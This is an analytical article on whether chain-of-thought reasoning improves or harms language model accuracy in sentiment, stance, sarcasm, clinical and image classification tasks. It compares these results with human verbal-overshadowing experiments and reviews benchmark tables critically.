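Adding four worked examples to the prompt could reverse the effect of reasoning. When Qwen3 8B classified news topics without examples, chain-of-thought raised its score from 78.3 to 83.9. With examples, chain-of-thought scored 85.0, slightly below direct prediction at 86.0. The reversal went the other way on question types, where chain-of-thought scored 5.9 points below direct prediction without examples but 7.6 points above it with them, partly because the examples made direct prediction worse. So even for one model and one dataset, whether reasoning helps or hurts may depend on the prompt.

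### Votes, trees and graphs

The other strategies in the benchmark combine several pieces of reasoning. Self-consistency has the model write several independent chains of thought for the same text and takes the most common label as the answer. Voting this way removes some random errors. If each chain has a 70% chance of being right on a two-class item, a vote among three is right 78% of the time. But if each chain has a 40% chance, the vote is right 35% of the time, so voting makes a consistent mistake worse. This may have happened with Gemma 3 4B, whose accuracy on sarcasm was 50.1% with a single chain and 39.1% with voting.

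Self-consistency usually did well on news topics, and it gave DeepSeek-V3.2 its best film-review score. Some of these gains may have little to do with reasoning. At a temperature of 0.9, a model sometimes outputs a label other than its most probable one, and voting corrects for this. Guo and colleagues didn't test a vote among several direct answers, which would have shown how much voting achieves by itself.

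Tree of thought turns reasoning into a search. The model writes several possible next steps, scores them, continues from the promising ones and can go back if a branch looks poor. Graph of thought also lets the model merge ideas from different branches. A lighter method, bagging of cues, collects independent observations about the text, draws a tentative label from each and combines the labels.

Tree of thought had the most extreme results. GPT-4o-mini's macro-F1 fell from 82.8 to 48.0 on news topics and from 85.4 to 53.5 on question types, but its score on irony rose from 66.7 to 75.5, the model's best result on that task. Guo and colleagues attribute the losses to noise from needless branching.

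The 512-token limit probably doesn't explain the collapse on news topics, although it may have cut off some outputs before the label. A missing label lowers recall but not precision, so when the classes are equally common, many missing labels would leave macro-F1 above accuracy. But GPT-4o-mini's macro-F1 was slightly below its accuracy of 49.2%. This argument wouldn't hold if the scoring program replaced missing labels with a default one.

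These methods are also expensive. The table shows average token use per run and average macro-F1 across the five datasets.

| Strategy | GPT-5.2 tokens | GPT-5.2 score | Qwen3 8B tokens | Qwen3 8B score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct prediction | 82,000 | 87.3 | 72,000 | 65.8 |
| Chain-of-thought | 170,000 | 87.1 | 124,000 | 73.9 |
| Self-consistency | 1,058,000 | 87.7 | 582,000 | 78.0 |
| Tree of thought | 1,405,000 | 88.0 | 2,192,000 | 69.4 |

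The choice of strategy hardly mattered for GPT-5.2, whose average accuracy stayed between 88.3% and 90.4% under all seven. Long reasoning had the highest macro-F1, 89.0, and used about 299,000 tokens. Graph of thought used five times as many tokens and scored slightly lower.

Guo and colleagues also measure efficiency by dividing macro-F1 by the number of tokens. Direct prediction was the most efficient in 18 of 20 comparisons for small models and in all 25 for large ones. This was almost inevitable, because a score can't exceed 100 and many of the strategies used 10 to 100 times as many tokens as direct prediction. The number of tokens needed for each extra point is a more useful measure. Moving GPT-5.2 from direct prediction to long reasoning added 1.7 points for about 217,000 tokens.

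### Better judgment or a different habit?

Some of the direct scores on sarcasm are strangely low. Gemma 3 4B had an accuracy of 28.6% and Qwen3 8B 32.1%, while random guessing would give 50% on a two-class task. Always answering "not sarcastic" would score 86%, because only 200 of the 1,400 test tweets are sarcastic.

The low scores mean these two models labeled almost everything sarcastic. The same two models also account for the whole average gain from chain-of-thought on irony and sarcasm. Chain-of-thought lowered the other seven models' macro-F1 by an average of 1.6 points on irony and 0.4 on sarcasm.

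Accuracy gives the total number of errors, and macro-F1 depends on how they divide between the classes. Together they allow a rough estimate of how many sarcastic tweets a model caught and how many others it wrongly flagged. One can then calculate d′, a measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of sarcastic tweets caught) − z(share of other tweets wrongly flagged).

Here z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A higher d′ means that the model separates the two classes better, regardless of how readily it answers "sarcastic". The counts below are estimates based on the assumption that nearly every output contained a readable label.

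| Model and strategy | Macro-F1 | Caught (of 200) | Wrongly flagged (of 1,200) | d′ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct | 62.1 | 95 | 210 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CoT | 52.2 | 190 | 605 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, direct | 32.0 | 200 | 950 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, CoT | 53.0 | 170 | 550 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 8B, tree of thought | 67.7 | 125 | 200 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, direct | 53.7 | 180 | 555 | 1.3 |
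| DeepSeek-V3.2, long reasoning | 64.0 | 190 | 400 | 2.1 |
| Kimi K2, direct | 56.4 | 195 | 535 | 2.0 |
| Kimi K2, long reasoning | 68.9 | 180 | 300 | 1.9 |

Tree of thought more than doubled Qwen3 8B's macro-F1, but there is no sign that the model became better at recognising sarcasm. It labelled far fewer tweets as sarcastic, and it no longer caught many of the ones that were. A higher probability threshold for the sarcastic label might have achieved much the same result without any reasoning.

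Llama 3.1 8B shows the reverse. With reasoning, its macro-F1 fell by 9.9 points, but its d′ rose. It caught about twice as many sarcastic tweets, but its score fell because it also flagged almost three times as many ordinary ones. The drop matters to users who care about macro-F1, but it doesn't mean that reasoning made the model worse at detecting sarcasm.

The best evidence for a real gain comes from DeepSeek-V3.2, which caught more sarcastic tweets with reasoning and wrongly flagged fewer non-sarcastic ones. Kimi K2's macro-F1 rose slightly more, but its d′ did not improve.

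The d′ estimates assume that the evidence for sarcasm follows a normal curve of the same width in both classes, and Qwen3 8B's estimate without reasoning is imprecise because the model correctly labelled nearly every sarcastic tweet. The broader pattern doesn't depend on d′. The four small models' macro-F1 on sarcasm ranged from 28.6 to 62.1 without reasoning, but only from 47.3 to 53.0 with chain-of-thought. Reasoning seems to have given the models similar labelling tendencies, which helped those that had worse tendencies without it and hurt Llama.

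### Clinical text

The largest study to find harm from reasoning covers clinical text. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages, using health records, case reports and online consultations. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the overall score of 82 models, or 86.3%. GPT-4o lost 3.5 points, DeepSeek-R1 2.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.6. The largest gain among the other 13 models was 2.2 points.

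Wu and colleagues tried five pairs of prompts on four models, and reasoning lowered the overall score in all 20 comparisons, by 1.2 to 3.4 points. The wording of one prompt therefore doesn't explain the drop. But the score also covers event extraction, question answering and summarization, and it averages accuracy, F1 and word overlap with a reference text, so it doesn't show how much reasoning hurt classification alone.

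Some of the loss may also come from unusable outputs. For one follow-up analysis, Wu and colleagues kept only models that gave a valid response more than 90% of the time when reasoning, which implies that some models fell short of that rate.

The same study also compared eight Qwen3 models with thinking mode on and off, and here reasoning helped. When the prompt asked only for an answer, all eight scored higher with thinking on, by about 2 to 6 points. Qwen3 8B scored 40.0 with thinking and 33.9 without it. When the prompt asked for a written step-by-step analysis, its scores fell to 37.1 with thinking and 33.3 without it.

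The headline figure covers 95 models, many of which already reason before they answer. For those models, the experiment compared reasoning with reasoning plus a further written analysis. The results are good evidence that a standard request to "solve it step by step" tends to hurt performance on these tasks, but not that deliberation itself does, because the Qwen3 models gained from the kind of deliberation they had been trained to do.

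### Stance

Sentiment and stance can differ. A tweet that angrily attacks people who refuse to wear masks is negative in tone but in favour of masks. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), a survey, states that explicit reasoning "consistently improves" stance detection when a prompt has few or no examples.

A later experiment found the opposite. *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media* (Beck, Yazdani and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on four sets of tweets. These are the macro-F1 scores of GPT-OSS-20B, which had the best average results.

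| Tweets about | Direct | CoT |
|---|---:|---:|
| Covid-19 (United States) | 65.1 | 55.3 |
| People and public issues | 62.5 | 53.5 |
| Company mergers | 60.3 | 58.8 |
| Covid-19 measures (Germany) | 45.2 | 45.3 |

On the first three datasets, chain-of-thought lowered the scores of all four models by varying amounts. GPT-OSS-20B is a reasoning model, so its "direct" answers may have followed hidden reasoning. Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B are not reasoning models, and they also scored lower with chain-of-thought.

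Background information worked better than reasoning. When Beck and colleagues added a short description of the tweet's target, written by another model, GPT-OSS-20B's score rose to 70.8 on the American Covid tweets and 67.2 on people and public issues. The model may have lacked facts that longer reasoning couldn't supply.

They also asked the model to review its own label and change it if necessary. This raised the score on the German tweets from 45.2 to 51.6, mainly because the model changed many labels to neutral, and 80% of the German tweets are neutral. On the other datasets, the review corrected about as many labels as it made wrong. As with sarcasm, extra deliberation helped when it moved the model towards whichever label was common.

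Two other studies found gains on stance, but they tested different tasks. In *Zero-Shot Stance Detection in the Wild* (2026), models read posts from the Chinese network Weibo and identified both the targets and the stance towards each. Chain-of-thought raised the stance F1 of Qwen2.5-7B from 65.1 to 69.3, that of GLM4-9B from 66.9 to 67.9 and that of DeepSeek-V3 from 70.6 to 71.1. The study scored stance only where the model had identified the target correctly, and reasoning improved target identification, so the scores with and without reasoning may cover different posts.

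*Evaluating Large Language Models for Stance Detection on Financial Targets* (2025) used company filings and transcripts of earnings calls. Its prompts included worked examples, and adding reasoning to them raised accuracy by an average of 4.2%. Such examples show the model how to decide whether a statement about debt or sales is favourable. Beck and colleagues only asked the model to reason, without this guidance.

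### Hate speech and disagreement among annotators

Hate speech is often implicit. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) reports that chain-of-thought greatly improves detection of implicit abuse, such as "He's one of those people", compared with direct classification.

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found that chain-of-thought improved hate speech detection on average, but the best single result came from direct prediction. Models of five sizes estimated the share of annotators who would call a post from Gab, a social network, hateful. An estimate above half counted as a "hateful" label. Without examples in the prompt, the average F1 was 29.4 for direct answers, 37.3 with chain-of-thought and 39.4 for DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled versions. With five examples, the gain from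 chain-of-thought fell to 3.3 points. The highest single F1 was 55.3, from direct prediction with examples, compared with 46.7 for the best chain-of-thought result.

The study's main question was whether models can predict how much people disagree, which matters to a moderation team that wants to send disputed posts to a human. When annotators had split almost evenly over a post, emotion label or chatbot reply, chain-of-thought brought ordinary models' estimates closer to the true split in 70% of comparisons. Reasoning models beat ordinary ones in only 18%.

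Ni and colleagues suspect that the cause is the training of reasoning models, which rewards finding a single correct answer. In a sample of 40 items, the reasoning model's output usually treated all annotators as applying the guidelines in the same way, while the ordinary model's output took their different backgrounds into account. Reasoning helped ordinary models, which fits this explanation.

### Rival predictors of a gain

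**Number of classes.** Huang and Wang explained the sentiment results by suggesting that reasoning helps when there are many labels. In their thinking-mode tests, reasoning lowered the score in 14% of comparisons on 27 emotions, against 36% to 57% on the simpler tasks. TextReasoningBench doesn't show this pattern. Small models lost most on its six-class dataset, and the largest gains were on two-class tasks. Its datasets all have far fewer than 27 classes, though, so reasoning might still help with many more labels.

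**Subjectivity** is a weak predictor of whether reasoning helps. Sentiment and stance classification are both subjective, but reasoning barely changed the sentiment scores on film reviews and lowered most of the stance scores on Twitter. Classifying news by topic is more objective, and chain-of-thought improved the scores of seven of the nine models on that task.

**Indirect meaning.** A better candidate explanation is the gap between a text's literal meaning and what its author means. It would explain why long reasoning helped large models more with sarcasm than with film reviews, and it fits the claims about implicit hate speech. But two of the five large models did slightly worse on sarcasm with long reasoning, and Kimi K2's gain may be only a change of habit. Reasoning also usually hurt stance classification of tweets, even though these are often indirect too, since many never name their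 target.

The studies disagree most about model size. Guo and colleagues found that large models benefit more reliably from reasoning, but in the two studies that found gains on stance, smaller models tended to gain more. Ni and colleagues found no evidence that the effect of reasoning depended on size.

Wu and colleagues report that weaker models lose more as a percentage of their own scores. The strongest fifth of their models lost an average of 5.8% and the weakest fifth 9.9%. The weakest models had low scores to begin with, so their loss was fewer than 2 points, while the strongest lost about 2.4. However, GPT-5.2, the newest large model in TextReasoningBench, was the least sensitive to the choice of strategy.

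Reasoning can help more when the items are harder. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared thinking and non-thinking modes on a related task, choosing the better of two chatbot replies. On ordinary conversations, both modes were right 93.4% of the time, so reasoning could add little. On difficult conversations, thinking corrected errors on 22.5% of the items. On questions that required reasoning, only the thinking mode was right on 16.6% of items, and only the non-thinking mode on 1.7%.

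Harder tasks tend to gain more from reasoning, partly because reasoning can only correct labels that the model would otherwise get wrong. But a low direct score doesn't guarantee improvement. GPT-OSS-20B scored only 62.5 on tweets about people and public issues when it answered directly, and chain-of-thought lowered its score by nine points.

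## Does reasoning spoil patterns that are hard to put into words?

Putting thoughts into words can make people worse at some tasks, such as recognising a face. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested language models on six such tasks and found that chain-of-thought clearly hurt performance on three. Studies of image classification have also found losses, mostly in small models. But two of the three tasks where Liu and colleagues found clear harm involve patterns that are easy to state, so the difficulty of putting patterns into words, the usual explanation for people, may not explain the losses in models.

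### The experiments on people

An artificial grammar is a small set of rules for making strings of letters. It works like a map of one-way streets with a letter on each street, where any route from the entrance to the exit spells a valid string. The psychologist Arthur Reber found that people who memorise some valid strings can later sort new strings into valid and invalid better than chance, although they can rarely explain how. People who looked for rules while memorising took longer to memorise the strings and usually sorted new ones less accurately.

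Fallshore and Schooler (1993), in *Post-encoding Verbalization Impairs Transfer on Artificial Grammar Tasks*, tested whether verbalising also hurts when it comes after learning. They had 21 students memorise 15 strings, such as PVV and PTTTVV. Ten students then spent four minutes writing down the rules they had learned, while the other 11 wrote down the rules of a sport. Everyone then sorted 88 cards with new strings, half of them valid (such as PTTVV) and half invalid (such as PTXVV).

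The students who had written about a sport sorted 56.1 cards correctly on average, and those who had written about the strings sorted 47.7. Guessing would give 44, so writing about the strings removed about two-thirds of the gain over guessing. The evidence is thin, and Fallshore and Schooler call it preliminary. With so few students, the reported test statistic corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.02. There is more evidence on looking for rules during learning, but it is mixed, and Liu and colleagues note that only some studies found harm.

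What people learn in these experiments may also be quite simple. Perruchet and Pacteau (1991), in *Implicit Acquisition of Abstract Knowledge About Artificial Grammar*, argued that knowing which pairs and triples of letters occur is enough to explain people's scores on standard tests. Fallshore and Schooler's strings support this. Although people find the pattern hard to notice, a one-sentence rule captures most of it: a string is accepted only if every pair of neighbouring letters appears somewhere in the 15 memorised strings. This rule sorts 38 of the 44 different test strings correctly (86%), far better than the students did.

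Faces are a more convincing example of something hard to describe. In a 1990 experiment by Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler, people watched a 30-second video of a bank robbery and did an unrelated task for 20 minutes. Some then described the robber's face for five minutes. Later, 38% of them picked the robber out of eight similar faces, compared with 64% of those who had given no description. Psychologists call this effect verbal overshadowing. A common explanation is that people recognise a face by its overall arrangement, whereas a description lists separate features.

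Many laboratories later repeated the experiment together and published the results as *Registered Replication Report* (2014). The number of laboratories comes from the Association for Psychological Science's *First-of-Its-Kind Registered Replication Report Examines Verbal Overshadowing Effect*, and the original result for immediate descriptions comes from Zwaan's *Verbal overshadowing* (2014). The table shows how much describing the robber lowered the share of correct identifications.

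| When people described the robber | Original loss (points) | Replicated loss (points) | Laboratories |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Soon after the video | 22 | 4 | 31 |
| After 20 minutes | 25 | 16 | 22 |

The effect is real but smaller than the original experiments suggested, and it depends heavily on timing. Its cause is still disputed. *Why do words hurt?* (2008) discusses three accounts: the content of the description interferes with memory, describing a face shifts people to a less suitable way of processing faces, or describing it makes them more reluctant to pick anyone.

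Every lineup in the replication contained the robber, so the results can't rule out that witnesses made fewer correct identifications because they were more reluctant to choose anyone, rather than because they remembered his face less well. Some later experiments suggest that witnesses do become more cautious, but *ROC analysis of the verbal overshadowing effect* found that people were worse at telling faces apart after an ordinary description. The same question arose with sarcasm, where reasoning often changed how readily a model gave a label rather than how well it separated the classes.

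In the third experiment, from 2013, Joseph Williams, Tania Lombrozo and Bob Rehder had people learn to sort vehicles into two groups. One feature usually predicted the group, but there were exceptions. According to Liu and colleagues, people who had to explain why each vehicle belonged to its group learned more slowly and made more errors, because explaining led them to look for a broad rule. Neither this effect nor the one on letter strings appears to have been replicated on the scale of the face experiments.

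### Letter strings

Liu and colleagues adapted the grammar experiment for language models. They generated 100 grammars. For each question, they showed the model 15 valid strings from one grammar and asked whether another string followed the same rules. Half of the 4,400 questions used an invalid string, made by changing one letter of a valid one, so guessing would score 50%. They told the models to answer only "Yes" or "No" in the direct prompt, and to reason before answering in the chain-of-thought prompt.

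| Model | Direct (%) | CoT (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 87.5 | 64.4 | −23.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9 | 57.1 | −8.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7 | 62.7 | −8.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0 | 62.0 | −6.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 60.5 | 58.3 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 51.5 | −2.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.7 | 57.9 | −1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9 | 67.7 | +1.8 |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell by far the most with reasoning, but it was also the only model that did the task well without reasoning, so the others' accuracy could not fall nearly as far.

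The abstract gives a larger figure, a drop of 36.3 points. On a subset of 440 questions, the reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7%, while GPT-4o scored 94.0% answering directly. Liu and colleagues compared two different models because they couldn't turn off o1-preview's reasoning, so the gap can't measure the effect of reasoning alone.

Their appendix has a better comparison, with a single model tested both ways on a subset of the same size. GPT-4o scored the same 94.0% when answering directly but 62.5% with chain-of-thought, a loss of 31.5 points. Tree of thought, which had the model write five candidate explanations and vote on them, scored only slightly higher, at 64.6%. The loss also appeared with simpler grammars, except the simplest, on which GPT-4o scored 100% either way.

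Liu and colleagues print one of GPT-4o's failures. The model had to judge from 15 examples, including DGBDC, FDQXDC and FDMQUQC, whether DGBDQC follows the same rules, which it does. GPT-4o wrote that all the examples have seven letters, although nine are shorter, and rejected DGBDQC for having only six. Every pair of neighbouring letters in DGBDQC appears in the examples, so checking the pairs would have given the right answer.

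In this case, the model failed because it wrote down a false rule and applied it, not because the pattern was impossible to describe. One example can't establish how often that happened, but it suggests a simpler explanation than the one psychologists offer for people. Reasoning may have given GPT-4o the chance to make mistakes that it avoids when it picks up the pattern directly from the examples.

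Choosing the wrong rule does not seem to be the only problem, because a better rule only partly helped. When Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to look for pairs of letters, it scored 68.4% on the 440-question subset, about six points better than with ordinary chain-of-thought but still far below 94.0%. They compare this score with GPT-4o's 87.5% on the full set, which makes the remaining gap look smaller. The model may have had trouble carrying out the check, which required listing dozens of pairs without a mistake. Models of that generation often misread individual letters because their tokens usually contain several.

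### Faces

For the face task, Liu and colleagues used an image generator to make 500 problems. Each model saw a face and had to find the same person among five other pictures, so guessing would score 20%. All the people in a problem matched the same description, which covered seven attributes including age group, eye colour and hair type, so these attributes couldn't identify the right person.

| Model | Direct (%) | CoT (%) | Change (points) |
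|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.0 | 29.6 | −14.4 |
| GPT-4o | 64.0 | 51.2 | −12.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.0 | 54.6 | −11.4 |
| InternVL2 26B | 9.2 | 6.0 | −3.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.8 | 94.8 | −3.0 |
| InternVL2 Llama3 76B | 15.8 | 13.8 | −2.0 |

All six models did worse with reasoning, and the results for four of them are good evidence of a loss. The results for the two InternVL2 models mean little because both scored below chance, and the 76B model's drop could easily be luck. Weaker models often answered that all the pictures showed the same person.

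This may differ from the loss that people suffer, though. The people in the robbery experiment had to remember a face, and the size of the effect depended on when they described it. The models had access to every picture throughout, so they did not rely on a memory that a description could disturb.

Another test by Liu and colleagues fits poorly with verbal overshadowing. It used 100 easier problems in which the five faces no longer shared a description. If reasoning hurts because words can't separate similar faces, the loss should shrink when the faces differ in ways that are easy to name, such as hair colour. Instead, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 61% to 32% with reasoning, a loss of 29 points compared with 12.8 on the harder problems. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that their finding generalises, but it also suggests that reasoning hurts for some reason other than a lack of words.

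Reasoning may lower accuracy because the model loses track of which picture is which while it writes. To check this, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o only two pictures and asked whether they showed the same person. Accuracy fell from 72% to 62% with reasoning, so this confusion probably isn't the whole explanation. However, the test had only 100 problems, too few to be sure that the 10-point drop is real.

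### Vehicles with exceptions

In the vehicle task, the model classified ten vehicles, one at a time, as Class A or Class B and received feedback after each answer on whether it was right. Then it went through the same ten again in a new order. The task ended when the model got all ten right in one pass, or after 15 passes. All earlier descriptions, answers and feedback stayed in the prompt.

Here is a sample list from the study, without three features unrelated to the class (transmission, seat covers and number of doors). Under the climate rule, cold-climate vehicles are Class A and warm-climate ones are Class B. The two exceptions appear to be D56KLM and F78QRS.

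| Licence plate | Description | Class | Climate rule |
|---|---|:---:|:---:|
| A23BCD | Drives on glaciers | A | A |
| B34EFG | Made in Norway | A | A |
| C45HIJ | Used in mountain climbing | A | A |
| D56KLM | Drives in jungles | A | **B** |
| E67NOP | Has treads | A | A |
| F78QRS | Heavily insulated | B | **A** |
| G89TUV | Made in Africa | B | B |
| H90WXY | Has wheels | B | B |
| J12ZAB | Lightly insulated | B | B |
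| K23CDE | Used on safaris | B | B |

A model that follows the climate rule gets eight of the ten vehicles right in every pass and never finishes, but one that looks up each licence plate in the earlier feedback can get all ten right from the second pass onwards.

GPT-4o behaved much like the first model when it reasoned, needing an average of 12.5 passes, and like the second when it answered directly, needing 2.9. With reasoning, its accuracy levelled off at about 80%, the share of vehicles that fit the climate rule. Reasoning also raised the average from 2.3 passes to 6.4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 2.4 to 5.5 for Claude 3 Opus. Counting passes makes the harm look larger than measuring accuracy would, because it gives no credit to a model that keeps classifying eight out of ten vehicles correctly.

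Reasoning did help GPT-4o on the first pass, when it had no earlier answers to look up and a general rule was useful. Liu and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought pushes models towards such rules even when the exact answers are already in the prompt, much as explaining pushes people towards them.

A further experiment doesn't fit this conclusion well. Liu and colleagues replaced the licence plate with a "plate type" that was always 0 for Class A and 1 for Class B. This gave the model a broad, simple rule with no exceptions, which it should have found if it was simply looking for the best general rule. GPT-4o needed an average of 1.84 passes when answering directly, but with reasoning it failed to finish within seven passes in 29 of 30 trials.

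GPT-4o may instead have given more weight to features that seemed meaningful. A vehicle's climate seems more relevant to classifying it than its plate type does. In the transcript that Liu and colleagues published, the model's reasoning even included the assumption that Class A vehicles were typically for heavy commercial use, which nothing in the task suggested.

Two instructions together removed the loss completely. Telling GPT-4o to focus on the licence plate helped only a little, and it finished 11 of 30 trials with reasoning. Telling it to check whether an earlier vehicle had the same plate helped much more, and it finished 14 of 15 trials, in an average of 3.6 passes. Given both instructions, it finished on the second pass in every trial, with or without reasoning.

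Deliberation itself therefore didn't cause the loss on this task. The model reasoned its way to a poor strategy, and it did well when given a good one. Supplying a strategy has limited practical use, though, because whoever writes the instructions must already know which feature matters.

### Three tasks where the human effect did not carry over

The other three tasks also come from experiments in which verbal thinking hurt people's performance. Reasoning had mixed effects on the models in these tasks, and some of the gains were very large.

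**Contradictions.** People get worse at noticing that two statements contradict each other if they first explain how both could be true. Liu and colleagues gave models pairs such as "If A, then it is always the case that B" and "A, but it is not the case that B", filled in with everyday sentences. Reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from about 52% to 94% on sentences from two standard datasets, and Llama 3.1 70B's from about 53% to 82%. Claude 3 Opus lost 3 to 8 points, and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost about 5 on those two datasets. Liu and colleagues suggest that models benefit because they saw a lot of formal logic in training, whereas the people in the original experiment were deliberately recruited for their lack of such expertise.

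People are better at judging how far a glass can tilt before it spills when they imagine tilting it than when they reason in words. The models had to choose among four water levels in a drawing. They scored between 35% and 42% when answering directly, and no model's score changed significantly with reasoning. Models have never tilted a glass, so they probably lack the motor intuition that reasoning in words could disrupt.

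**Apartments.** In the original study, people saw 48 statements about four apartments for a few seconds each. They chose better after a distracting task than after deliberating, plausibly because they couldn't hold all the details in mind. The models could reread everything, and reasoning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by 10 to 14 points. The prompt also stated how much the tenant liked or disliked each feature, and the correct answer was the apartment with the highest average rating. This made the choice a long sum, and Sprague and colleagues found that chain-of-thought helps most with that type of task. Llama 3.1 70B did far worse with reasoning, mainly because it often failed to return an answer.

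These explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them separately. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that they may have removed the effect seen in humans when they adapted the tasks. A model that had to choose an apartment from memory might, like people, do worse after deliberating.

### Is human overthinking a useful warning sign?

Liu and colleagues propose looking for harm from chain-of-thought on tasks where verbal thinking hurts people, and then asking whether models share the limitation responsible. To test this heuristic, they compared their 50 results with 378 comparisons from Sprague and colleagues' experiments. They used bootstrapping, drawing 100,000 random samples of 50 from the 378 comparisons. None of the samples had an average loss as large as that in Liu and colleagues' results, and only 11 had at least as many individual losses.

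This result is weaker than it sounds because the 378 comparisons include many on mathematics and logic, where reasoning brings large gains. Almost any set of tasks without much calculation would look bad beside them. In Liu and colleagues' own tasks, leaving out the three vehicle comparisons, which they report mainly in passes, reasoning lowered accuracy in 27 of 47 comparisons, but the mean loss was only 0.3 points. Without Llama's unanswered apartment questions, the mean becomes a gain of almost two points.

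The 50 results also come from only six tasks and often from the same models, so they are far from independent. A fairer test would compare many tasks where deliberation hurts people with other tasks that need little calculation. So far, three of the six tasks chosen with the heuristic have shown large failures, so it is useful for deciding what to test but doesn't justify turning reasoning off without testing.

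### Image classifiers trained with and without reasoning

Words may also fail to capture the important differences between similar objects in photographs. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *To Think or Not To Think*, used reinforcement learning with four labelled images per class to train two versions of Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that reads images and text. One version had to write out its reasoning before giving a label, and the other could give only the label. Across 11 datasets, the version that reasoned averaged 81.3% accuracy and the other averaged 84.4%.

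Li and colleagues say that training without reasoning did better on 10 of the 11 datasets, but their scores show nine wins, a tie on aircraft and a loss on pets. Reasoning lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 80.2% on car models and from 58.0% to 49.5% on satellite images. These two datasets account for 60% of the total difference, and the average difference on the other nine was 1.5 points.

A larger, 7-billion-parameter version of the model scored 77.3% with reasoning and 81.9% without it on four of the datasets. Li and colleagues added a control in which the model answered first and then gave a brief explanation. It scored 80.9%, so moving the reasoning after the answer recovered most of the loss. This is better evidence that order matters than the label-first prompt in the financial news study, where the label definitions also changed.

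Much of the harm seems to have come from training rather than from reasoning about a particular photograph. Li and colleagues took models trained to reason and told them to skip the reasoning at test time. The models did worse on the datasets they had trained on, perhaps because the new prompt was unfamiliar, but often did better on other datasets. They also found that accuracy rose more slowly during training when the model had to reason first, and they suggest that writing before the answer slows learning.

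During training, the models' responses also became much shorter at certain points, just as accuracy jumped. A developer might leave reasoning out to save training time alone, since training on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, took 1,587 minutes with reasoning and 94 without it.

*Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (Zhu, Su and Liu, 2026) also tested models without extra training. The models had to name the exact type of aircraft, flower, car or pet in a photograph. The table compares their average accuracy on all four datasets with their accuracy on pets.

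| Model | All, direct (%) | All, CoT (%) | Pets, direct (%) | Pets, CoT (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 60.5 | 55.9 | 56.4 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 61.2 | 57.8 | 51.4 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.7 | 51.8 | 52.5 | 62.4 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 28.9 | 26.8 | 48.1 | 50.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 29.3 | 25.9 | 37.6 | 42.8 |

Reasoning lowered every model's average accuracy but raised its accuracy on pets. Zhu and colleagues write that reasoning lowered accuracy on all the datasets, but their pet results contradict this. Pets were also the only dataset where reasoning improved accuracy in Li and colleagues' main comparison.

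The exception might support the idea that reasoning hurts when differences are hard to describe. People have written a great deal about how dog and cat breeds look, including their coats, ears and faces, whereas similar cars may differ in small details that few people describe. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would be easy to test by measuring how accurately written descriptions alone distinguish the classes in each dataset.

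Zhu and colleagues instead blame the length of the reasoning. They rewarded Qwen2-VL-2B for keeping its reasoning within a set range, and accuracy fell as they raised the range from 0–20 characters to 60–80. But 80 characters is only about a dozen words, so this experiment provides little evidence about long deliberation. Their best method, which limited reasoning to ten characters, averaged 86.5%, slightly above the 85.2% for answers alone. Ten characters only fit a word or two, so this isn't good evidence that reasoning helps.

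Poor reasoning doesn't fully explain the loss. Zhu and colleagues trained the same small model on explanations written by GPT-4o, a much stronger model, and it averaged 72.0%, compared with 80.2% when trained on labels alone. Most of that gap came from cars, where the model scored 52.3% with explanations and 80.0% with labels alone. On flowers and pets, the two methods were less than half a point apart.

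All these image classifiers had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and researchers still disagree about how to train them. *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models* (2026) trains without reasoning by default, citing Li and colleagues' results. *Fine-R1* (2026) instead uses chain-of-thought to improve recognition of closely related categories.

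### Newer models

Liu and colleagues tested only models from 2024 or earlier, so the sizes of the losses they found may be badly out of date. Their datasets are public, but nobody appears to have published a rerun of the six tasks on 2026 models.

Some evidence suggests that reasoning can still hurt newer models on other tasks. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of commonsense questions, found that extended thinking helped with some categories, such as understanding what a speaker intends, and hurt with others, such as naive errors about physics. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the non-thinking version of Qwen3-VL, a vision model, beats the thinking version at locating objects in images and several other tasks, though the two versions also had different training.

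A rerun should use models with a thinking mode. The vehicle task would be especially informative because GPT-4o looked up the licence plates only when told to, and a stronger reasoning model might do so without being told.

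## How can written reasoning lead to a different label?

Researchers have proposed at least five ways that writing out reasoning could change a label. The evidence for three of them comes from experiments that altered a prompt or a model and measured the result, though only one of these was tested on text classification. The other two describe most directly how a right label becomes a wrong one, but the evidence for them comes from researchers' readings of selected outputs.

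### Small flaws that gain weight

Huang and Wang read their models' outputs to find out why reasoning might hurt sentiment analysis. On clearly positive reviews, the outputs often mentioned a minor fault, such as a weak subplot, before the label, and this occasionally changed the label to negative.

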